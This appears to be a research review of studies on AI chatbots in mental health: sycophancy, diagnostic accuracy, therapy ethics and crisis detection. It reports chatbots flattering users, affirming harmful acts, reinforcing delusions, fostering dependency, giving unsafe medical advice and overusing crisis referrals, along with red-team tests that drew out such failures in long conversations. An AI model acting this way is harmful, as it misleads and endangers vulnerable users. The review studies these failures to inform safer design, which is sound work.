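The widest comparison between chatbots and people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It tested 11 models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, and measured how often their replies explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. Across the tests, the models did this 49% more often than people did. They also affirmed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

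Another of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This selection overstates the contrast with people, because a chatbot that blamed every poster would have matched the community's verdict every time. The general advice questions don't have this flaw, and the models affirmed users more than people did on those too.

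Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages, two for each of 30 decisions, to 102 models from 17 companies, including current models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The comparison ran to September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has not risen or fallen significantly since 2024, and having three of the models reason for longer before answering made little difference.

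Companies' tests suggest more progress. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, against 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early live use, sycophancy with the main GPT-5 model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Both sets of findings could be right if companies have removed much of the blatant flattery but left a milder habit of listing more reasons for the user's view than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann's messages mostly concern money, risk and policy, so their results give little direct evidence of how a current model handles someone's account of their marriage or of being persecuted.

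### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" afterward and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

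People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them.

These experiments compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition and no group that decided without a chatbot, so the disapproving replies may have caused some of the gap by making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict. Among 1,099 participants, they found no increase in blame toward the other person and no loss of perspective-taking.

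Their three-week study found a slower effect. It randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact slightly lower than the neutral group did (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. The statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to how close the chatbot came to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

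Evidence on how sycophantic chatbots affect users' beliefs is mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's narrower summary of its results, standard models had no effect on attitudes, while models told to be sycophantic sometimes shifted them. PsyPost reported that the sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they are better than average. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for that effect over three weeks and did not find it.

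*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, tested people on a puzzle with a hidden rule. Using a popular chatbot with its default settings left them more confident but no closer to finding the rule. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems. More of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one.

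Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment provides the strongest evidence against the common fear that chatbots' flattery pushes people further the way they already lean. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions, such as how much to invest or give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. If the fear were right, people with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart. The standard chatbot instead brought them closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

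A sycophantic chatbot can have this effect because it still passes on information. About 38% of the arguments it raised opposed the user's view, and people may have allowed for its bias. The convergence nearly disappeared with the version told to be more sycophantic, so flattery did have a downside for participants. The effect was also weaker among people who seldom used AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, likewise cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when an AI system justified it badly.

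This is reassuring, but someone with a mild preference about an investment is in a very different position from someone who has been convinced for weeks that their neighbors are spying on them. Facts can change a person's mind in a short chat about money, but a chatbot can check little about the neighbors' motives. Knowing that a chatbot may flatter them may not be enough to protect users either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Those who suspected sycophancy spiraled into false beliefs much less often than those who didn't, but some still did. Assessing real cases of delusion, and lawsuits over them, requires a different kind of evidence, as does studying conversations with vulnerable users, whom researchers usually simulate for safety.

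### Validation in therapy

A defender of agreeable chatbots could object that therapists validate people too. Someone who feels ashamed or afraid will often stop talking if the first response is a correction, and some treatments use validation as an explicit technique. In dialectical behavior therapy, for example, the therapist accepts that a patient's feelings make sense while also helping the patient change their behavior. On this view, a chatbot that challenged every statement would be worse than a sycophantic one.

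The objection is right about feelings, but it doesn't justify endorsing the beliefs that come with them. Suppose someone says that their coworkers are plotting against them and that they are too frightened to sleep. A therapist can say that this sounds exhausting and ask what happened at work, which accepts the fear without confirming or denying the plot. A chatbot that says the coworkers are clearly jealous supports the belief in a plot without any evidence. Similarly, when someone says their family would be better off without them, a good reply takes the despair seriously but disputes the conclusion.

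One way to tell sympathy from agreement is to ask whether the reply would still be appropriate if the user's belief were false. "That sounds frightening" would still be appropriate, but "they are out to get you" would not. The test is harder to apply to vague reassurance. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's words but approves of an act that may have hurt someone.

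The experiments suggest that developers can make chatbots warm without having them endorse what users say. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and endorsement separately, and a warm, human-like tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. Neither experiment tested therapy, and withholding endorsement may have a drawback. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt less understood by a neutral chatbot than by one that affirmed their views, even though both had the same instructions on tone.

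Therapists also follow validation with questions. Wei cited a study in which general-purpose chatbots gave more validation, reassurance and direct advice than human therapists did, and asked too little about the person's situation. If a chatbot reassures the frightened worker before asking what happened, the conversation may never reveal whether the threat is real or whether the worker has a plan to respond to it.

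## Tests of chatbots' answers and diagnoses

A chatbot that reassures a user before asking what happened can also give wrong advice, because the right answer often depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. Physicians who rated chatbots' answers to medical questions repeatedly found this fault.

### Answers to medical questions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots the same 222 questions and had physicians rate all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Their study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026. The questions were about general medicine, split almost evenly among internal medicine, children's health and women's health. The researchers chose common search-engine queries, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and typed each into the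 chatbots' public websites with nothing added. They collected nearly all the answers between September and December 2024.

An answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, and as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama (mostly version 3.1). Claude had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 5.0%, and GPT-4o the highest, at 13.5%.

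Some answers were false or dangerous. More than one chatbot recommended giving water to infants, which can kill them. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. When asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted the user's own diagnosis and did not mention that the pain could be early labor. The chatbots almost never began with a question, but the physicians marked this as a fault only when it made the answer problematic.

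The same habit could do harm in mental health, where someone who asks how to sleep better may be grieving, drinking heavily or becoming manic. But the study's error rates don't apply to mental health questions, because advice about infant fevers and advice about panic attacks require different knowledge. Few of the study's questions involved mental health. One was about what to do for a suicidal child, and Llama's answer did not include going to an emergency room if the child was actively suicidal.

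Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so a strict or lenient rater could shift the rates. The comparison between chatbots is fairer because each rater judged all four. Draelos and colleagues did not have physicians answer the same questions. They expect physicians to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because physicians know their patients, but they did not measure this. Companies have since replaced all four models.

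### Diagnoses from written cases

Researchers usually test language models' psychiatric diagnoses with vignettes like those medical schools use for teaching. A 2026 review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, found that models did well in most of the seven vignette studies it covered, and sometimes matched or beat mental health professionals. Those studies mainly tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period.

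*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on a harder task. The models had to list every diagnosis that applied to each of 106 vignettes from a casebook for DSM-5-TR, the current American manual of mental disorders. The casebook lists 163 diagnoses in total.

| Model | Diagnoses given | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
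|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 |

All four models found most of the disorders, but they also added many that were not among the casebook's diagnoses. About a quarter of o3-pro's diagnoses and more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were wrong. Every model diagnosed at least one disorder in a vignette about a person who had none.

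The researchers then had each model review its own list, two diagnoses at a time, and decide whether the patient needed both. This helped the weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a great deal, removing 54 wrong diagnoses and only 3 correct ones. It did little for the stronger model, o3-pro, removing 8 wrong diagnoses and 9 correct ones.

False diagnoses would make up a larger share of the total among the general public than among the patients in a casebook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot recognizes a disorder in 80% of people who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 10% of those who don't. If p is the share of users who have the disorder, the chance that a diagnosis is right is

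0.8 × p / (0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

In a clinic where half the patients have the disorder, 89% of those who received the diagnosis would have it. If only 5% of users had the disorder, that share would fall to 30%.

Accuracy also varies greatly by disorder. *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025) tested four models on simulated conversations between a therapist and a client. It scored them by F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% when there are none. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 99% on post-traumatic stress disorder and 96% on obsessive-compulsive disorder. On adjustment disorder, which is excessive distress after an event such as a divorce, three of the four models scored below 3%, and the best, Qwen-QWQ, scored 40%.

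The models often labeled adjustment disorder as depression. This matters because many people presumably turn to a chatbot soon after a breakup or losing a job. The models also often confused depression with bipolar disorder, which is dangerous because antidepressants alone can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder.

### Ratings of interviews

Models perform worse in studies that use material from real patients, and they also err in the opposite direction. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tested models on 555 interviews with people whose diagnoses came from a standard structured interview. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%, depending on the model and the disorder. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini were the most consistent.

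Even the upper figure overstates how well the models detect PTSD. If 15% of a sample has PTSD, a program that always answers "no" is 85% accurate but detects no one with the condition. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for this, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The models scored only 0.16 to 0.38.

The study also found that models were more likely to give a diagnosis when people described trouble functioning, and less likely when people described protective circumstances, even if they also described symptoms. A chatbot with this tendency might overlook severe depression in someone who mentions a loving family and a steady job. Models can infer that a casebook vignette probably describes a disorder, which may be why they overdiagnose in that test and discount symptoms in this one.

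*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GLM-4-Plus on records from Chinese hospitals. The models were less accurate with rare disorders and with adolescents and young adults, the age group in GAO's one-in-five figure. All three models are old, and current ones may not have the same weaknesses to the same degree.

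*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with clinicians. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three filmed interviews. The researchers asked 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, to watch one or more films and rate 100 possible symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Ten models rated the same symptoms from transcripts. Three experts agreed on the correct ratings.

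| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 tied for best overall and did better than about 64% of the clinicians, but none of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Clinicians did better as a group. Their most common rating was wrong on 69 of the 300 items, while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84, even though it also benefited from a vote across three attempts.

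Clinicians tended to rate symptoms as present or absent when the experts thought there was no way to tell. GPT-5.1 was more likely to rate a symptom as impossible to assess when the experts thought it was absent. Clinicians as a group reported 14 symptoms that the patient didn't have and missed 6 that the patient did. GPT-5.1 wrongly reported 9 and missed 5.

Because the mistakes differed, the model could be useful as a second opinion. Lenz and colleagues simulated pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on about a third of the ratings. Letting GPT-5.1 settle these disagreements gave the right answer more often than picking one of the two ratings at random. It helped more than a board-certified clinician did for depression and mania, but less for schizophrenia.

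Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as restlessness or a face that shows little emotion, can be rated only by observing the patient. In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 rated none of these nine correctly. Giving it the video might have helped, but someone who types to a chatbot provides no video. The results concern symptoms rather than diagnoses, and they come from only three interviews, all of them acted.

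### Why a vignette is easier than an interview

In a vignette, someone has already done much of a clinician's work by asking the patient the right questions, deciding which answers matter and putting them in clinical terms. For example, a vignette might say, "Last spring she slept three hours a night for ten days and felt full of energy," which points to bipolar disorder. In a real interview, the same woman may complain only of feeling hopeless. She remembers the spring as a good time and has no reason to mention it, so the interviewer has to think to ask about it.

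The way a clinician runs an interview affects what a model can learn from the transcript. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), models rated the symptoms of people at high risk of schizophrenia. They usually did better with interviews that followed a set list of topics than with free-form ones. The researchers suggest this is because a transcript mainly contains information about whatever the interviewer asked. For example, if the interviewer never asks about hearing voices, the transcript is unlikely to show that a patient hears them.

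*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they liked. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than those who chose their own source.

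The scenarios covered physical illness, and the participants were healthy people playing a role. They had the facts in front of them and no reason to hide any. A depressed person who is ashamed of their drinking would probably tell a chatbot less. The three models were also older, and newer models may ask better questions.

### When the AI asks the questions

On 22 October 2026, Science published a study in which a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, did better than physicians at working through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the results.

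*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. The system or physician being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient. An AI called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. It gives no hints, and if asked for a test that isn't in the file, it invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. When the system or physician commits to a diagnosis, another AI compares it with the published one.

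MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five physicians. The first ranks the likely diagnoses, the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported on the results in Science. Microsoft's MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

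Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy may come from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with only a short prompt, and 85.5% in the most accurate MAI-DxO setup. GPT-4o scored 49.3% with the short prompt. Models therefore improved greatly at this task within about a year, and studies that used GPT-4o, such as the one by Draelos and colleagues, may be weak evidence of what current models can do. But the prompt told the models to ask questions and order tests. Someone who types a worried message into a chatbot gives no such instruction, and a model that can take a good history may still answer without asking questions first.

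The Microsoft study undermines one version of GAO's claim that chatbots lack clinical judgment. Choosing the next question is part of that judgment, and an AI system can now do it very well in some fields. At least some of this skill probably carries over to mental health.

Less of this performance might carry over to psychiatry than the scores suggest. The gatekeeper answers every specific question truthfully and in clinical language, but a patient may be ashamed, fear being sent to a hospital, or sincerely believe that nothing is wrong, as people in a manic episode often do. Psychiatrists also have few tests to order. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but blood tests and scans mainly rule out physical causes of psychiatric symptoms.

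The correct answer is also less certain in psychiatry. In the field trials for DSM-5, which appeared in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for PTSD but only 0.28 for major depressive disorder. A system scored against clinicians' diagnoses can't be much more accurate than those diagnoses are.

The study has limits even for general medicine. Physicians worked alone, although in practice they would refer many of these cases to specialists. The simulation didn't measure whether patients would have recovered. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

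A test with simulated psychiatric patients gave lower scores. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) created the patients from real records and set rules for what each would reveal. A patient might volunteer one fact, give another only in reply to a direct question, and at first withhold a sensitive one. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, interviewed 81 of these patients in Persian, with at most 16 exchanges each.

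The model's first-choice diagnosis exactly matched the record in 42 cases (51.9%) with simple instructions, and in 49 (60.5%) with a private notepad, interviewing advice written by experts and a diagnostic manual. The seven-case difference could be due to chance. In a separate check of the simulated patients, two psychologists interviewed 30 of them, also with a limit of 16 exchanges, and reached the recorded diagnosis in 29. These were different patients, so the results can't be compared directly with the model's, but the check suggests that 16 exchanges were often enough for a skilled interviewer.

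Mohammadi and colleagues also had the model interview 101 volunteers. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each supported any diagnosis. The model's decision matched theirs in 79.6% of cases with the extra tools and 65.4% with simple instructions. Because the psychologists worked from the model's interviews, they also lacked any information the interviews didn't cover. The agreement therefore shows how well the model interpreted the volunteers' answers, not whether it missed a disorder.

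### Conduct

A therapist can diagnose a patient correctly and still behave badly, for example by promising secrecy they can't keep or treating problems beyond their training. In a study published in 2025, Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University tested chatbots against professional standards of conduct. They worked for 18 months with seven trained peer counselors and three licensed psychologists. The counselors discussed their own problems with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to use cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The team also simulated some sessions from records of human counseling.

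The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation in 137 sessions and sorted them into five groups. Chatbots gave generic advice that ignored a person's circumstances. They dominated the conversation and sometimes reinforced harmful beliefs. They also showed cultural and other biases in their replies, and handled crises poorly. The fifth group, "deceptive empathy", covers phrases such as "I understand", which suggest a bond that the researchers consider false. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the study as evidence of systematic violations in areas such as risk management, confidentiality and referral.

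The study is good evidence that the violations occur even when a chatbot has instructions to follow a recognized therapy. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because it was designed to catalog kinds of violation. The models are also out of date, and the people who talked to them were counselors, who may notice and correct poor advice that a patient would accept.

The charge of deceptive empathy is the most debatable, because human counselors also say "I understand" when they only partly do, and most users know they are talking to a program. But that knowledge may not protect them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not make it less persuasive.

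Ethics codes also expect therapists to recognize when a case is beyond them. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), which compared models with human peer counselors, found that the models did not refuse to continue when users disclosed substance use, self-harm or specific mental disorders. But a refusal can do harm if the person has nobody else to turn to, and the study also warns about abandoning vulnerable users. A good chatbot would keep talking with the person while helping them reach someone qualified. Researchers who count only refusals would not distinguish it from a chatbot that carries on without offering that help.

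Newer tests are meant to score models against such standards. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) rates models' ethical reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of the American Psychological Association's five general principles, which include avoiding harm and respecting people's rights. A model that reasons well about confidentiality may still break it later in a long chat, so *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tests whether models keep to their obligations as a conversation develops. Its rules come from Chinese sources, including the national Mental Health Law and a 2018 ethics code for psychologists, so a model could pass without meeting an American licensing board's expectations.

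## Tests of how chatbots respond to a crisis

When someone is in immediate danger, a chatbot has to recognize it and help them reach someone who can help. Companies add guardrails so that this doesn't depend entirely on the model. Researchers test the model and guardrails together by writing to the chatbot as a person in crisis would and judging its replies.

### From a message to a crisis line

Many guardrails start with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. It reads the user's new message, and sometimes part of the earlier conversation, and scores how likely the user is to be in danger. When the score passes a threshold the company has chosen, the software takes some action. Developers also train the chatbot's own model on sample conversations in which the right reply responds to signs of distress, so the model works as a second detector.

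The mildest action is to change the answer. The software can add an instruction to the model's context, for example telling it to leave out dangerous details and ask whether the user is safe. It can also pass the conversation to a different model, or check the finished reply and block it. The chatbot can refer the user to a crisis line, either in its reply or in a box the app displays regardless of what the model writes. In the United States this is usually the 988 Lifeline. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* describes the service as free, confidential and always open, and reports that calls, texts and chats to it rose by 23% in fiscal year 2025.

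The strongest action is to tell someone else. ChatGPT can send an email, text message or push notification to a parent who has linked their account to their child's. Other companies have a person on call who reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that in tests of therapy apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Some states now require companies to have a crisis protocol.

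If the detector misses the danger, none of the later steps happen. Even when it catches the danger, the software may do the wrong thing, such as blocking a reply when the user needs one.

### How many alerts would be right

Detection is difficult partly because danger is rare. Take a million users, of whom 0.15% are in danger, which is close to OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT users in a given week. Suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people in danger, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. Then

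- people in danger: 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500
- found: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425, with 75 missed
- false alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- share of alerts that are right: 1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

About one alert in eight is right. As with diagnoses, that share depends on how common the problem is. If half the people were in danger, 99% of the alerts would be right.

A company can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The first row below shows a lower threshold and the last row a higher one, both with invented figures.

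| Sensitivity | Specificity | People found | People missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | about 1,000 | 55% |

Human reviewers could filter out the false alarms, but only at great expense on the largest services. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and at the rates in the middle row, the detector would flag 11.4 million of them every week. At five minutes per flagged user, OpenAI would need about 24,000 full-time reviewers.

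The best threshold depends on the response it triggers. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a company can tolerate many false alarms. Alerting a parent is riskier because it reveals a private conversation, and some teenagers are afraid of the parent who would receive the alert. It therefore makes sense to show a crisis line at a low score and alert a parent only at a high one. But a teenager who sees a crisis line too often may stop reading it before they need it. The Youth AI Safety Institute asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ADHD that the institute's psychiatrists thought didn't call for a crisis resource, and 27 of the replies included one.

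### Replies to single messages

In the simplest tests, researchers send a chatbot one message and judge its reply. The best-known is a 2025 study by Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford, which Digital Health Insights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025) summarizes. The researchers wrote messages that showed symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania, and judged the replies against clinical guidelines. Some messages were indirect, such as one that reported bad news and then asked a seemingly ordinary factual question. A therapist would recognize this as a warning sign, but several chatbots simply answered the question.

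The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, did worst on delusions, where 45% of their replies were appropriate. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, replied appropriately 40% of the time across the test. Sixteen licensed therapists did so 93% of the time, which shows that the task was possible. Giving the models detailed clinical instructions did not bring them up to the minimum standard, and larger or newer models were not consistently better. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how the chatbots people use now would respond.

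For a 2025 study in Psychiatric Services, McBain and other RAND researchers had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those in the lowest. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered directly did not follow the clinicians' ratings. The companies have since replaced the versions tested.

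For a 2025 study in Scientific Reports, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski wrote to 29 chatbots as a user whose suicidal thoughts grew more serious with each message. They judged what the chatbots offered the user rather than whether they answered or refused. A direct answer isn't always a failure, since someone who asks for suicide statistics may be writing an essay, and a refusal alone doesn't help someone in despair. None of the chatbots met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and fourteen met neither.

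*Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorted more than 2,000 messages from 12 public sources into six kinds of crisis, and rated replies from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. The models were fairly reliable when someone disclosed a crisis explicitly. They handled indirect and ambiguous signals worse, and often gave formulaic replies that didn't fit what the person had written. All three are small, cheap models, so the results better represent what a company might use to save money than the best models available at the time.

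### Whole conversations

People rarely announce a crisis in their first message, so Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) compared how chatbots responded to single messages and in extended conversations. The children's advocacy group worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, who based the scenarios on their experience with patients. The scenarios covered 13 conditions, including eating disorders, psychosis and self-harm, and the signs emerged gradually.

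The tests, run in the autumn of 2025, covered four chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI with Llama 4. All but Claude were tested on teen accounts with their built-in protections. Claude has no teen accounts because Anthropic requires users to be at least 18.

The chatbots usually replied appropriately to brief, clear statements about suicide or self-harm, and the researchers thought that companies had greatly improved these replies. In longer conversations, performance "degraded dramatically". The chatbots missed warning signs spread over several messages, which the researchers call breadcrumbs. They also suggested physical causes for psychiatric symptoms, followed side topics and kept giving general advice when a teenager needed urgent care. The researchers concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health support.

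Two of the companies objected. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the tests took place before Meta "introduced important updates to make AI safer for teens". A representative of another company said the assessment did not reflect safeguards such as local crisis lines, break reminders and alerts to parents. The second objection is partly right, because the researchers say they judged only the chatbots' replies and did not evaluate parental alerts. But an alert would not correct a reply that attributes a teenager's hallucinations to lack of sleep, and it depends on software detecting the same warning signs.

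Six months later, Mpathic, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, found much the same pattern. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), it had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. A Nature Medicine study of 810 simulated conversations found that chatbots often amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026). This differs from missing a crisis, because a chatbot can recognize that someone is anxious and still make the anxiety worse, for example by reassuring them every time they ask.

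AI therapy apps vary widely in safety. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers again worked with the Stanford psychiatrists and held more than 3,100 exchanges with five of these apps. They rated one of the most popular an unacceptable risk but found a safer design among the five. Parents can therefore learn little from a therapy label about how an app will respond in a crisis.

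### Why hints and long conversations are harder

A single hint of a crisis is weak evidence, because most people who sleep badly, give away a pet or apologize to an old friend are in no danger. Several hints together are stronger evidence, so a detector has to combine them across messages.

Suppose each such hint is four times as common among people in danger as among everyone else, and the hints are independent of one another. Both assumptions are invented for the example. With 0.15% of users in danger, the odds that a given user is in danger are about 0.0015 to 1 before any hint, and each hint multiplies those odds by four.

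| Hints taken into account | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0015 to 1 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.006 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.024 to 1 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.38 to 1 | 28% |

A classifier that scores each message separately never gives a score above 0.6%, however many hints the user gives. One that scores the whole conversation reaches 28%, which is surely enough reason to ask the user directly. However, scoring the whole conversation takes more computing power, and the hints may be spread across different chats.

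A chatbot's model receives the earlier turns of a conversation along with each new message, so Common Sense Media's researchers are not literally correct when they write that chatbots process messages somewhat independently. But the model can still give an earlier message too little weight. If a user mentions not needing sleep, then spends twenty messages on a school project, the model's most likely next words concern the project.

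Safeguards that depend on the model's behavior also weaken in long conversations, because the company's instructions become a smaller share of the text and the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. OpenAI has admitted that its guardrails become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

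Researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Trained testers tried to draw harmful behavior out of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and succeeded in 18 of the 20. The most common fault, in 15 conversations, was going along with the user in the face of a crisis. The chatbot encouraged emotional dependency in 10 conversations and reinforced delusions in 10. These results don't show how often ordinary long conversations go wrong, because the testers were looking for failures, concentrated on the topics where they found them most easily, and used one small model.

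Nobody has a good way to measure when a conversation goes wrong. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the safety of each reply in a conversation, but the clinicians agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so the researchers dropped the measure. The same clinicians agreed fairly well when they checked final replies against a list of specific requirements.

### Results for current models

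Those lists are the basis of the main DistressBench test, which covers 25 models from ten companies. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 have a single message and nearly all the rest have three. For each conversation, the clinicians also settled what a good reply should do and gave every item a weight from 1 to 20. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its items and added 1,731 of their own. A reply's score is

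score = total weight of the items it satisfies / total weight of all items

Three AI models judged every reply by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

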